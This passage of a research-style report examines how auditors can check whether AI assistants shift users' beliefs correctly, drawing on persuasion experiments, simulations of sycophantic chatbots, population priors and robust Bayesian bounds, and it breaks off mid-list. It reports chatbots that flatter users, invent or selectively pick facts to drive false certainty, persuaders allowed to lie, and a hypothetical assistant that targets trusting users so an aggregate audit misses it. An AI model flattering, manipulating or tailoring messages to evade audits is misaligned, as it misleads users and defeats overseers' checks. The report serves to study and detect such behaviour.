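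Aina proves which combinations of posteriors a persuader can produce this way. Each posterior the persuader wants after a possible result has a best fit, which is the highest fit of any reading that leads to it. The combination is possible if and only if these best fits add up to at least 100%. Here they are 40% and 68%, which add up to 108%. A persuader who wanted the user at 90% after either result would have only 22% + 22% = 44%. The limit weakens as the number of possible results grows. With five possible results, an assistant could lead someone who starts at 20% to any belief after each of them, and two results are enough for someone who starts at 50%. Adding one imaginary result that never happens removes the limit, much as the signal that never occurs did in Molavi's theorem.

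An auditor who checks one message at a time would miss this, because each posterior follows from Bayes' rule under the story the user has adopted. The auditor can easily detect it by asking the user, after she has heard both stories but before the result arrives, what she would believe after each possible result. She would answer 50% and 29%. Both are above 20%, so no forecast over them can average to 20%, and her answers fail Bohren and Hauser's first condition.

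### Advisers and investors

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested whether people choose a reading of the evidence by how well it fits. Participants played advisers and investors. Each pair saw a company's record of success or failure over ten years and knew that its chief executive had changed once in that period. The investor had to estimate the company's chance of success under the current chief executive. The adviser sent a narrative made up of three numbers: the year of the change, the chance of success before it, and the chance after it. A third of advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low, and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew this but didn't know which kind of adviser they had.

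In one version of the experiment, with 180 advisers and 180 investors, the advisers knew the true numbers. In another version of the same size, the advisers knew only what the investors knew, so an investor who could analyse the record perfectly had nothing to learn from the narrative. Advisers moved investors' estimates in the direction they wanted in both versions. *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025), a plan for follow-up experiments, puts the baseline effect in the second version at 4.8 percentage points.

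The advisers seem to have understood that fit matters. Those who wanted a high estimate overstated the chance of success under the current chief executive and understated it under the previous one, which made their whole story fit the record better.

How well a narrative fitted the record did predict whether it persuaded investors. In a third version, investors chose between a human adviser's narrative and a computer's, without knowing which was which. The experimenters kept the computer's claim about the current chance of success the same and changed only the rest of its narrative. When the computer's narrative fitted the record well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's (standard error 2.4 points). In a separate round, the computer reported the true numbers, and investors chose the human's narrative 49% of the time.

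But investors were far less consistent than the theory assumes. Barron and Fries's estimates imply that if one narrative fit the data as well as possible and the other as badly as possible, an investor would still choose the worse one about 20% of the time. A developer therefore couldn't treat the 50% limit in the supplement example as more than a tendency.

Barron and Fries also tried three ways to protect investors from advisers who knew the truth but had a reason to distort it:

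- telling investors what their adviser stood to gain;
- asking investors for their own explanation of the record before they saw the adviser's;
- hiding the record from the adviser.

None of these measures brought investors significantly closer to the truth on average. Their estimates were about 15 points off without any protection, and each measure changed this by less than a point. Disclosure made investors more sceptical, but about 30% of the narratives from these advisers were truthful, and investors may have become more suspicious of those too.

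The second result matters most for an auditor. Asking people to write down their own reading of the evidence first did not keep them from being misled, so an auditor who elicits a user's likelihood before a conversation can't assume that the user will stick to it.

### A chatbot that agrees with everything

A person's likelihood also includes a model of the speaker, meaning her beliefs about why the assistant says what it does. An assistant can exploit mistakes in that model without offering any new reading of the data. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this with a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly and a chatbot that tends to flatter her. She starts out 50% confident in a claim that is in fact false. Each round has four steps:

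1. She argues for or against the claim, at random, in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% confident in it, she argues for it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. With some fixed probability, the chatbot flatters her by reporting whatever would best support the view she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
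4. She updates her belief.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven frequencies of flattery, from never to always. They counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim at any point.

They began with a naive user, who thinks that every reply is a true fact chosen at random, so she gives each reply a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in favour of whatever it supports. Since 1.5 to the power 12 is about 130, she becomes more than 99% sure of a false claim once she has heard twelve more replies for it than against it. If the chatbot never flatters, the chance that she ever reaches this point is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. When the chatbot always flattered, she reached it in half of the conversations, because the replies contain no information about the truth and her first few statements determine which side she ends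 up believing. Even a chatbot that flattered only 10% of the time produced significantly more false certainty than one that never did.

Invented facts alone don't account for this. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users, but the flattering chatbot misled more users at every level.

### Truthful flattery and wary users

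As a possible remedy, Chandra and colleagues tested a chatbot that still flatters but cannot make things up, because it can choose only between the two true facts. The naive user reached false certainty less often with this version, but the rate still rose with the level of flattery. Even at 10% flattery, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

If the chatbot always flatters the user but reports only true facts, it can support her when she argues for the false claim unless both facts point towards the truth, which leaves 1 − 0.6² = 64% of cases. When she argues against the claim, it has to report a fact in favour of it only if both facts point that way, which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time. A user who is 50% confident in the false claim hears support for it in 40% of replies, the same as from an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than 71% confident, she hears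 support in more than half of the replies, and her belief tends to keep rising.

Another remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues' informed user knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters. She starts by treating every flattery rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and learns about the rate and the claim together. She reached false certainty much less often than the naive user. With the chatbot that makes things up, she reached it significantly more often than in the impartial baseline when the chatbot flattered 10% to 50% of the time. At higher flattery rates, she reached it less often because she noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the replies. With the truthful chatbot, false certainty kept becoming more common as flattery increased, and was significantly above the baseline from 20% upwards. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected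 truths are harder to recognise as flattery than inventions.

They conclude that neither remedy, nor both together, is a complete cure. This is correct, but a user whose model of the chatbot is right is much better protected than the naive user. When a Bayesian with the right model first becomes 99% sure of something, she will be wrong at most about one time in a hundred. If she starts at 50%, her chance of false certainty, averaged over the levels of flattery she considers possible, can't exceed 1/99. Some of that chance is ordinary bad luck, which even an honest source couldn't prevent. The naive user's model of the chatbot is wrong, so this limit doesn't apply to her, and her rate of false certainty can reach 50%. Even a rate of 1% would mean ten million people if a billion used the chatbot.

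Real users may not behave like either of them. Chandra and colleagues mention two men in widely reported cases who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but still became more delusional.

### The same problem in people

Batista and Griffiths' experiment with number triples is the closest test of truthful flattery on real people. The chatbot that confirmed participants' guesses never showed them a false example, because every triple also had to follow the actual rule. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 in each of three rounds. Between the first and the last, confidence changed as follows:

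| Who chose the triples | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- |
| Chatbot told to confirm guesses | +9.5 points |
| Unmodified GPT-5.1 | +5.4 points |
| Chatbot told to contradict guesses | −20.6 points |
| Fixed list that ignored guesses | −56.8 points |

People who saw the fixed list lost the most confidence, although they were also the most likely to find the rule. Among participants who never found it, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 points with the contradicting one. About 16% of those who saw the fixed list gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those with the confirming chatbot, but these missing ratings are too few to explain a difference of 66 points.

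Whether a participant's rise in confidence is reasonable depends on how she thinks the chatbot picks triples. Suppose she guesses "even numbers going up by two" and the next triple is 8-10-12. Among the even numbers up to 20, her rule allows 8 triples, while the actual rule (any three even numbers) allows 1,000. If she thinks the chatbot picks at random from the triples that the rule allows, 8-10-12 is 125 times as probable under her rule as under the actual one, and she should become much more confident. If she thinks it picks a triple to fit her guess, 8-10-12 is equally probable under both rules, and her confidence should not change.

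Tests that use only records of belief can also miss this kind of flattery. In Batista and Griffiths' mathematical model, the examples arrive exactly as often as users expect, so the average belief stays the same and the movement test does not detect the flattery. Chandra and colleagues' always-flattering chatbot is easier to detect. A naive user who is 60% confident in the false claim expects to hear support for it in 52% of replies, but hears it in 60%. Her belief therefore drifts away from 50% faster than it should, which the movement test would detect given enough conversations.

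### Which likelihood should the auditor use?

The subjective standard uses the person's own likelihood, but if a conversation can change it, the auditor has to decide which one to use. If the auditor uses the likelihood each user holds at the end of the conversation, the user who accepted the story about late meals passes, and so does the naive user who is 99% sure of something false, because both applied Bayes' rule correctly.

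If we judge by the likelihood she held at the start, the assistant that reinterpreted her diary fails, but so does one that explains something correctly. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of having a disease before she tests positive for it. She thinks the test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags only 1% of healthy people, so she puts her chance of being ill at 48%. An assistant tells her that the test actually flags 9% of healthy people, and she correctly lowers her estimate to 9%. Under her original likelihood, the estimate should have stayed at 48%, so the assistant fails even though it made her more accurate.

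A more consistent approach is to treat the new reading as itself a message. The auditor would then ask how likely the user thought the assistant was to offer this reading if the supplement works, and how likely if it doesn't. If she knew that the seller's assistant finds a favorable explanation for every diary, the story about late meals would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and she should have stayed at about 23%, the probability based on her own reading of the diary. The patient has reason to change her mind if she thinks her assistant would quote that error rate only if it were true. In both cases, the verdict depends on what the user believes about the assistant.

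With the truthful flatterer, a user's conclusion can depend heavily on how often they believe the chatbot flatters. Suppose a user who starts at 50% argues for the false claim in 32 straight rounds, and hears 22 replies that support it and 10 that don't. The table applies Bayes' rule to this conversation for different fixed values of that belief.

| How often she thinks it flatters | Ratio for a supporting reply | Ratio for an opposing reply | Final belief in the false claim |
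| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 1.5 | 0.67 | 99% |
| Half the time | 1.38 | 0.58 | 85% |
| Three quarters of the time | 1.34 | 0.52 | 51% |
| Always | 1.31 | 0.44 | 11% |

If the chatbot does always flatter, the accurate standard gives 11%, so a user at 99% is 88 points too high. She passes the subjective standard if she believed that it never flatters. Checking each message separately could miss most of the error, even under the accurate standard. A supporting reply moves the naive user from 50% to 60% when it should move her to 57%, which is within a tolerance of 5 points. Only the opposing replies fail, because each moves her from 50% to 40% when it should move her to 31%. An opposing reply should count heavily because a flatterer sends one only when it has no supporting evidence to send.

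The auditor can find out how often the assistant flatters by sampling its replies to people who argue opposite sides. To learn how often the user thinks it flatters, the auditor could ask her how often it would have backed her up if she had argued the other way. But her answer would have to be very precise. If she says 75% but could mean anything from 65% to 85%, her final belief under Bayes' rule could be anywhere between 32% and 68%.

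## Can a population's priors stand in for one person's?

A population prior is a distribution of priors estimated across many people and used in place of one person's. It can support conclusions about groups of users, but it leaves any one user's prior uncertain. An auditor who uses a population prior needs to question only a sample of users, so most users are never asked a question that might change what they think.

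### Estimating a population prior

The usual tool is a hierarchical model, which estimates people's individual priors together with the distribution those priors come from. Suppose an auditor asks 1,000 users how likely a supplement is to work before they talk to the assistant. The estimate then takes four steps:

1. Assume that priors follow a bell curve across users, with an unknown average and spread.
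2. Assume that each report is the user's prior plus a random error. Asking some users twice gives an idea of how large the errors are. Suppose their standard deviation is 15 points.
3. Work out the curve. If the reports average 40% and have a standard deviation of 25 points, the priors have a standard deviation of 20 points, because 25² = 20² + 15².
4. Return to the individuals. The best estimate of a user's prior is a weighted average of her report and the group's average, with a weight of 20²/25² = 0.64 on her report.

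A user who reports 70% therefore gets an estimate of 0.64 × 70% + 0.36 × 40% = 59%. The estimate is closer to the group's average because an unusually high report probably includes an upward error. (In practice, auditors would use the logarithm of the odds, since a bell curve over percentages runs below 0% and above 100%.)

For a user whom the auditor has asked, the estimate of her prior still has a standard deviation of 12 points. For a user whom the auditor never asked, the estimate is 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so priors of 20% and 60% are each one standard deviation away. If she reads a message with a likelihood ratio of 6, those priors lead to posteriors of 60% and 90%. This range is far too wide to check her belief to within 5 points.

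Pooling people's data helps when each person provides some information about the quantity but too little for a precise estimate, but it can't be relied on when the data leave the quantity ambiguous for everyone. In *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, Spektor and Kellen (2018) tested a proposal to use the distribution of estimates from one group of people as a prior when estimating the characteristics of others. They simulated people with known characteristics, such as how fast they learn from rewards, and tried to recover those characteristics from the simulated choices. The borrowed distribution did not reliably improve the results, while small changes to the experiment clearly did. Spektor and Kellen point out that the method is circular if the borrowed estimates have the same ambiguity.

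An auditor who has only posteriors cannot work out the population's prior, however many users there are, because the same posterior fits many pairs of prior and likelihood ratio. The population prior therefore has to come from reports that users make before they see the message.

### Why the average prior is not enough

Even with accurate reports of users' priors, an auditor can go wrong by averaging the priors before applying Bayes' rule. Suppose half the users start at 5% and half at 75%, and all of them read a message with a likelihood ratio of 6.

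| | Prior | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical half | 5% | 24% |
| Confident half | 75% | 95% |
| Average over all users | 40% | 59% |
| Bayes' rule applied to the average prior | 40% | 80% |

If the assistant is honest and every user follows Bayes' rule, the average posterior is 59%. An auditor who expected 80% would conclude that the users had moved 21 points too little. The mistake can also hide manipulation. If the assistant pushed the sceptical half of the users from 5% to 65%, the average would be 80% and the assistant would pass the audit, even though the evidence justified moving those users only to 24%.

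Using the average prior always overstates how far the average belief should move, unless everyone has the same prior or the message is uninformative. When the likelihood ratio is above 1, the curve of posterior against prior flattens as the prior rises, so the average of people's posteriors is lower than the posterior computed from their average prior. When the ratio is below 1, the curve bends the other way, and using the average prior overstates the fall in belief.

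The auditor can avoid the error by applying Bayes' rule to every prior in the distribution and then averaging the results. The average, 59%, is the right benchmark for the average user, but it can be wrong for every individual user. Someone who ends at 60% is close to the benchmark, but she is 36 points too high if she started at 5% and 35 points too low if she started at 75%.

To certify that the assistant doesn't move more than a given share of users too far, the auditor has to check individuals in a random sample. Suppose the auditor compares the priors and posteriors of 300 users and finds no violation. If 1% of all users had been moved too far, a sample of 300 would miss them all only 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the assistant moves fewer than 1% of users too far. In a population of a million, that could still be almost 10,000 people,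 and the auditor wouldn't know who they were. The calculation also assumes that each check is accurate, which is doubtful because people's reports contain errors.

### What separate groups can't show

Many persuasion experiments avoid asking for priors by randomly dividing people into a treated group, which receives the message, and a control group, which doesn't. The control group shows what the treated group would have believed, on average, without the message. But because nobody belongs to both groups, the experiment reveals only two distributions of beliefs, and many patterns of individual change could explain the difference between them.

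Suppose 70% of the control group give a claim a 20% probability of being true, and the other 30% give it a 60% probability. In the treated group, half give it 20% and half give it 60%. The table shows the two extreme possibilities for what the message did.

| Effect of the message | Fewest changes | Most changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raised belief from 20% to 60% | 20% of users | 50% of users |
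| Lowered belief from 60% to 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Left belief at 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Left belief at 60% | 30% | 0% |

The average rises from 32% to 40% in both columns, so the average effect doesn't distinguish them. The message raised the beliefs of at least 20% and at most 50% of users. In general, if a share c of the control group and a share t of the treated group hold the higher of two beliefs, the share of users whose belief the message raised is at least t − c (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of t and 1 − c. Adding participants makes the estimates of t and c more precise but does not close the gap between the bounds.

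Similar reasoning works for beliefs anywhere on the scale. Choose a cutoff y and a distance d. Anyone who would be above y + d with the message, but no higher than y without it, has moved up by more than d. So:

share raised by more than d ≥ share of treated group above y + d − share of control group above y

If 30% of the treated group have a credence above 65% and only 10% of the control group have one above 40%, the message must have raised the credence of at least 20% of users by more than 25 points. If the message had no evidential value, this would prove that the assistant had broken the guarantee for many people.

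Proving that an assistant is safe is much harder, because the average effect can be small even when some individual effects are large. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, the chatbot's average effect was 0.034 standard deviations. Everyone could have shifted very slightly, or 5% of people could have shifted by 0.68 standard deviations while nobody else moved.

If the message never lowers anyone's belief, the share of people whose belief it raised in the table's example is exactly 20%. That assumption can fail, because a recommendation can lower the confidence of a Bayesian who thinks the assistant promotes bad products. A better option is to ask everyone for a prior first, then compare treated and control users who reported the same prior. This usually narrows the bounds, but it brings back the problems of elicitation.

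### Do people share priors?

Using a population's priors for one person is most reasonable where people have learned from the same world. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates to predict everyday quantities from a single observation. One question was how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 35 minutes. Each student answered one question on each of five topics.

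They compared the answers with Bayesian predictions. The priors came from real records, such as the earnings of 5,302 films. For the likelihood, they assumed that a person is equally likely to come across something at any point in its course. The prediction was the median of the resulting posterior, and its form depended on the prior:

- Life spans roughly follow a bell curve around 75 years, so the prediction for a man of 18 or 39 is about 75, while a man of 96 gets only a little more than his current age.
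- Most films earn little and a few earn a great deal, so the best prediction multiplies the earnings so far by about 1.5. A film that has made $40 million should end at about $60 million.
- For the reigns of pharaohs, the best prediction adds a fixed number of years to the reign so far.

The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones for life spans, film earnings, film running times, the lengths of poems and terms in the US House of Representatives. They were close for cakes but too high for pharaohs, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, and the median answer was 30 years. With a prior based on that answer, the Bayesian prediction adds about 12 years to the reign so far, compared with about 6 using the historical record, and it closely matches the students' predictions. An auditor therefore can't assume that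 a population's prior matches the true frequencies.

They also inferred a prior from students' guesses about how long they would spend on hold to a telephone box office. The best-fitting prior implies that callers expect the total wait to be about a third longer than the wait so far. They could recover this prior only by assuming a likelihood and assuming that people apply Bayes' rule to it.

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) replied that the accuracy might be a property of the group rather than of each person. They showed that the group's predictions would look much the same if each person remembered only two relevant examples. The supplement case shows how this could happen. If a fifth of supplements work and each user judges by two she has tried, 64% of users will have seen neither work, 32% will have seen one work and 4% will have seen both work. Their priors will be 0%, 50% and 100%,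 which average 20% although nobody holds that prior. After a message with a likelihood ratio of 6, their average belief should rise to only 31%, compared with 60% for a person who started at 20%.

*Iterated learning*, which uses each answer to generate the next question, can help tell these accounts apart. Suppose an auditor asks a user whether each of a series of imaginary supplements works. The user is told only whether an honest assistant would mention a favourable trial of the supplement, which it does for 60% of supplements that work and 10% of those that don't. If she answers "works", the next message has a 60% chance of mentioning a favourable trial; otherwise, it has a 10% chance.

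Suppose her prior is 20% and she answers in proportion to her belief, so she says "works" 60% of the time after a mention and 10% of the time without one. After an answer of "works", the chance that her next answer is also "works" is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%. After "doesn't work", the chance that her next answer is "works" is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 15%. Whatever her first answer was, the share of "works" answers settles at 20%, because 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%. Her prior can therefore be read from her answers without her stating it.

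*The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) applied iterated learning to everyday quantities. The results did not fit the theory that each person remembers only a few examples, which suggests that individuals know a good deal about these quantities. This doesn't show that people share priors about supplements or conspiracy theories, where their experience and sources differ much more.

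Iterated learning also requires the auditor to know how the user interprets the messages. The seller's assistant mentions a trial 90% of the time, whether or not the product works. If the auditor used its messages while the user still believed that it mentions a trial 60% of the time when the product works and 10% when it doesn't, she would answer "works" 55% of the time. The auditor would then record her prior as 55% when it was 20%. The method can also fail if she always gives the more likely answer instead of answering in proportion to her belief.

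### Simulated people

A developer could also simulate a population of users and test an assistant on them. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* and compared the simulations with records of real conversations. Their analyses cover 255 conversations, nearly all between a US participant and GPT-5, which tried to change the participant's mind and was allowed to lie. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end.

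Repeated ratings show differences between people that an average hides. In 84 of the conversations, the proposition was "Social media are making people stupid". Moore and colleagues used an algorithm to sort these participants into two groups. In one, 44 people moved an average of 4 points in GPT-5's target direction. In the other, 40 people moved an average of 44 points, typically shifting a long way early on and then drifting partly back. The overall average, about 23 points, describes neither group. The algorithm would have split any collection of people in two, though, so this doesn't prove that there are two distinct kinds of people.

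Their simulated person is a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked beliefs with probabilities for how each depends on the others. It works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four beliefs that bear on the proposition, such as whether constant use of social media shortens attention spans, and decides how to link them.
2. A second model predicts how a randomly chosen American adult would answer true-or-false questions about these beliefs and the proposition. Its predictions supply the network's probabilities.
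3. During the conversation, a third model splits each message into at most five claims. It scores each claim's direction, its relevance to the beliefs, and its use of logic, emotion and the speaker's authority.
4. A formula converts the scores into likelihood ratios, which update the network.
5. The third model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

For a claim that supports the persuader's side, the formula is:

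likelihood ratio = 1 + (force/3) × relevance × (2 × support − 1)

Support runs from 0.5 for a neutral claim to 1 for one that fully favours the persuader. With a force of 1.5, a relevance of 0.8 and a support of 0.9, the ratio is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.32. That would move a belief from 50% to 57% in the direction the persuader wants.

Language models assigned the scores behind these ratios, which nobody measured in people. They also supplied the network's starting probabilities, so the population prior is itself a model's guess about Americans. Force is a further problem for an auditor because it depends on which style of rhetoric sways the simulated person. An emotional appeal gets a larger likelihood ratio when the listener is emotional. This may help predict what she will believe, but it treats her susceptibility as if it were evidence. If an assistant frightened her into changing her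 mind, the whole change could count as correct Bayesian updating in the network.

Moore and colleagues compared the network with a plain language model playing the participant, and with a language model whose prompt described the network's beliefs and links.

| Who plays the participant | Human-likeness (0 to 100) | Error in predicting real people | Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim |
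| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | 14.3 points | −6.9 points |
| Plain language model | 64.7 | 14.5 points | +7.6 points |
| Language model with the network in its prompt | 64.2 | 14.5 points | +9.8 points |
| Real people | 80.0 | 15.1 points | not measured |

GPT-5.4 produced the human-likeness scores from each conversation and the belief ratings. The scores show that another language model rated the network's behaviour as human-like, which is weak evidence about whether the network's likelihood ratios are right.

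To measure prediction error, Moore and colleagues started each simulation from beliefs similar to a real participant's, then averaged its errors in predicting her final beliefs and how much her related beliefs changed. The differences between simulations are tiny, and they treat them as a pilot result. All three errors are nearly three times a tolerance of 5 points. Using one real participant to predict another who had started with similar beliefs did no better, so a more lifelike simulation might not help much unless the auditor also knew more about the user.

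The last column compares GPT-5 with a persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true or false. Both language models moved more in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case about internet censorship, the plain model barely moved when GPT-5 argued but moved 89 points when the other persuader repeated its claim. When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, the repeating one came second with the plain model, first with the model that had the network in its prompt, and last with the network. An auditor's choice of simulated user can therefore determine which assistant looks dangerous.

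### People who update in different ways

People in a population can differ in how they update as well as in their priors. No single updating rule makes people easiest to persuade in general, so an auditor cannot cover the worst case for every assistant by simulating users who follow one rule. Two examples show this. In both, the users have a prior of 20% and understand how the assistant chooses its messages.

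In the first, a seller wants users to be at least 50% confident, so that they buy. A Bayesian's posteriors average 20%, so the seller can get her to 50% at most 0.2/0.5 = 40% of the time. Another user is harder to persuade because she moves only half as far as Bayes' rule says. To get this user to 50%, the seller needs evidence that would take a Bayesian to 80%, which can arrive at most 0.2/0.8 = 25% of the time.

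Now suppose an adviser wants users to take a standard dose if the supplement works and nothing if it doesn't. Users take a standard dose if their confidence that it works is between 50% and 80%, and a double dose above that. If the adviser reveals that the supplement works, the Bayesian's confidence rises to 100% and they take a double dose. The user who updates half as far reaches 60% and takes the standard dose, so in this case the slower user is easier to steer.

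*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) gives the general result for updating rules that turn the correct Bayesian posterior into some other belief in a fixed and reversible way. For any two different rules of this kind, one of which may be Bayes' rule, neither is better for the persuader in every problem. The theorem concerns how well persuaders do, so it doesn't help an auditor find out which rule people follow.

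Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, cite this theorem as a reason to simulate many kinds of listener. They turned historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey into a game in which a prosecutor presents evidence over three rounds. GPT-5-mini played the court and was instructed to follow a particular updating rule. They trained three small language models as prosecutors, either against Bayesian listeners only or against a mixture that included listeners who cling to their priors and others who overreact to evidence.

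They then tested the prosecutors on simulated listeners with updating habits estimated from the verdicts in 446 real court sessions. The listeners' belief in the defendant's guilt rose by the following amounts on average:

| Prosecutor | Trained on Bayesian listeners | Trained on a mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7 points | 44.0 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.4 points | 34.4 points |
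| Mistral-7B | 41.9 points | 39.0 points |

Two of the three models became much more persuasive after practising on varied listeners. Testing only on Bayesian listeners can also hide a risk. In separate games in which one model tried to get money or a secret codeword out of another, Cheng and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 posed minimal risk to simulated Bayesians but often succeeded with other kinds of listener.

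The listeners' habits are less realistic than their basis in court records might suggest. To estimate them, Cheng and colleagues used a language model's ratings of how strong the evidence was in each of 56,623 cases. A court that seems to overreact may have judged the evidence to be stronger than the model's rating. For example, squaring a likelihood ratio of 2 has the same effect as taking a ratio of 4 at face value. Thirty-five crowdworkers checked a sample of similar ratings, and their figures correlated with the model's at 0.62 to 0.65, but the agreement was probably higher because they started from the model's ratings and adjusted them.

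The estimates had some predictive value. In ten court sessions, five of seven language models matched the real verdicts 5 to 9 percentage points more often when prompted with the fitted equation than when prompted with a description of the judge's character. The other two did about 2 points worse.

### When the assistant tailors its messages

A population model can fail completely if the assistant treats users differently. Suppose 10% of users are especially trusting, and an assistant can identify them from the way they write. It always tells these users about a favourable trial, whether or not the supplement works. It tells everyone else about a favourable trial only if the supplement works.

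| Users | Trial mentioned if it works | Trial mentioned if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting 10% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Other 90% | 55.6% | 0% | Unlimited |
| All users together | 60% | 10% | 6 |

An auditor who counts messages across all users gets the same figures for this assistant as for the honest one. If every user starts at 20% and goes to 60% on hearing about a trial, the assistant passes with a gap of zero, because the update matches the population's likelihood ratio. Although that ratio is correct for the population as a whole, it is wrong for every user in it. The message is uninformative for the trusting users, who should have stayed at 20%, and conclusive for the others, who should have gone to 100%.

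The auditor could estimate separate figures for different groups, but would have to know which groups matter. An assistant can respond to anything a user has written, and twenty yes-or-no traits define more than a million groups. Most of these groups would have no users in the auditor's sample.

A better way is to keep the user's side of the conversation fixed. The auditor takes the real conversation up to the message and reruns the assistant from there many times, with supplements that work and supplements that don't. This gives a likelihood ratio for what the assistant tells this particular user, and it would reveal the ratio of 1 for a trusting user. The reruns have to include any other information the assistant had about her, such as its memory of earlier conversations, or the assistant may not recognise her as trusting.

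Rerunning the assistant doesn't reveal her prior, but the auditor may not need its exact value. Suppose she ends at 60% after a message with a likelihood ratio of 1, and the auditor has good reason to think she started at either 5% or 75%. Her belief should not have moved, but it moved by 55 points in the first case or 15 in the second, so the message fails a tolerance of 5 points either way.

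## What can be guaranteed for every prior in a set?

An auditor who doesn't know a user's prior can still judge the assistant if every prior the user might have had leads to the same verdict. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. They take all the priors they can't rule out, apply Bayes' rule to each one, and report the range of posteriors. Any conclusion that holds for every posterior in that range also holds for the user's, provided her real prior is in the set.

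### Three kinds of set

With two hypotheses and a likelihood ratio L, a prior p leads to the posterior pL/(1 − p + pL). This rises with p, so the auditor only has to update the lowest and the highest prior in the set. Robust Bayesians usually describe the set in one of three ways:

- *Interval.* The prior is between l and u. The posterior is then between lL/(1 − l + lL) and uL/(1 − u + uL).
- *Contamination.* The auditor starts from a base prior p₀, such as the average among similar users, but lets a share ε of the user's belief come from anywhere. Her prior is (1 − ε)p₀ + εr, where r can be any number from 0 to 1. It is therefore between (1 − ε)p₀ and (1 − ε)p₀ + ε, and these two values go into the interval formula.
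- *Bounded density ratio.* The user's prior odds differ from the base odds by at most a factor of k. Her posterior odds are then between L × base odds/k and L × base odds × k.

| Set | Priors | Posteriors if L = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval from 15% to 30% | 15% to 30% | 51% to 72% |
| Base prior of 20%, contamination of 10% | 18% to 28% | 57% to 70% |
| Base prior of 20%, odds within a factor of 1.5 | 14% to 27% | 50% to 69% |

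These sets are similar for a moderate prior but differ a lot for an unlikely claim. With a base prior of 1%, contamination of 10% allows priors from 0.9% to 10.9%, so a message with a likelihood ratio of 20 gives a posterior between 15% and 71%. If the set instead allows prior odds within a factor of 1.5 of the base odds, the same message gives a posterior between 12% and 23%. An auditor checking messages about medical scares would get much narrower bounds from the second set, but would have to justify it with careful measurements of small priors.

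### A guarantee that needs no set

Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule in odds form gives:

log posterior odds − log prior odds = log likelihood ratio

The prior doesn't appear on the right-hand side. A user who goes from 20% to 60% multiplies their odds by 6, and so does one who goes from 50% to 86%. If the auditor has measured a user's prior and posterior exactly, she doesn't need a set of priors, because she can divide the posterior odds by the prior odds and compare the result with the message's likelihood ratio.

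The same cancellation leads to a guarantee for every possible prior. Suppose a developer can show that users' odds always move by the correct factor to within a factor of R. We can work out how far a user could end up from the correct posterior:

1. If the correct posterior odds are x, hers are at most Rx.
2. The gap in probability is then Rx/(1 + Rx) − x/(1 + x).
3. This is largest when x = 1/√R, where it equals (√R − 1)/(√R + 1). By symmetry, the same limit applies if she ends too low.

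| Error in the factor (R) | Largest possible gap, whatever the prior |
| --- | --- |
| 1.22 | 5 points |
| 1.5 | 10 points |
| 2 | 17 points |
| 6 | 42 points |

So if users never misjudge a message's likelihood ratio by more than a factor of 1.22, none will end more than 5 percentage points from the accurate posterior. The last row describes the seller's assistant. Its message is uninformative, but users treat it as having a likelihood ratio of 6. The user it misleads most starts at 29% and ends at 71%.

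The guarantee applies only to a single message. If a user overrates ten messages in a row by a factor of 1.22 each, the errors multiply to a factor of about 7.3, which allows a gap of up to 46 points.

The likelihood is still the main obstacle, because the developer must know the correct factor before it can show that users are close to it. Under the subjective standard, the guarantee is empty unless somebody has independently measured the user's own likelihood.

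### Pass, fail or undecided

In practice, audits have to allow for uncertainty about both the prior and the likelihood. Suppose a user gave a claim a 20% probability, then read a message with a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4. Bayes' rule puts her posterior between 33% and 50%. If she reports 60%, she has moved too far even if the likelihood ratio was 4, the value most favourable to the assistant.

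Now suppose the auditor knows only that she started somewhere between 15% and 30%. Her correct posterior could then be anywhere from 26%, if she started at 15% and read a message with a ratio of 2, to 63%, if she started at 30% and read a message with a ratio of 4. Ending at 60% would be a serious failure in the first case but fine in the second, and the auditor can't tell which one happened.

An honest audit therefore needs three verdicts:

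- *Pass:* the gap is within the tolerance for every combination of prior and likelihood ratio in the sets.
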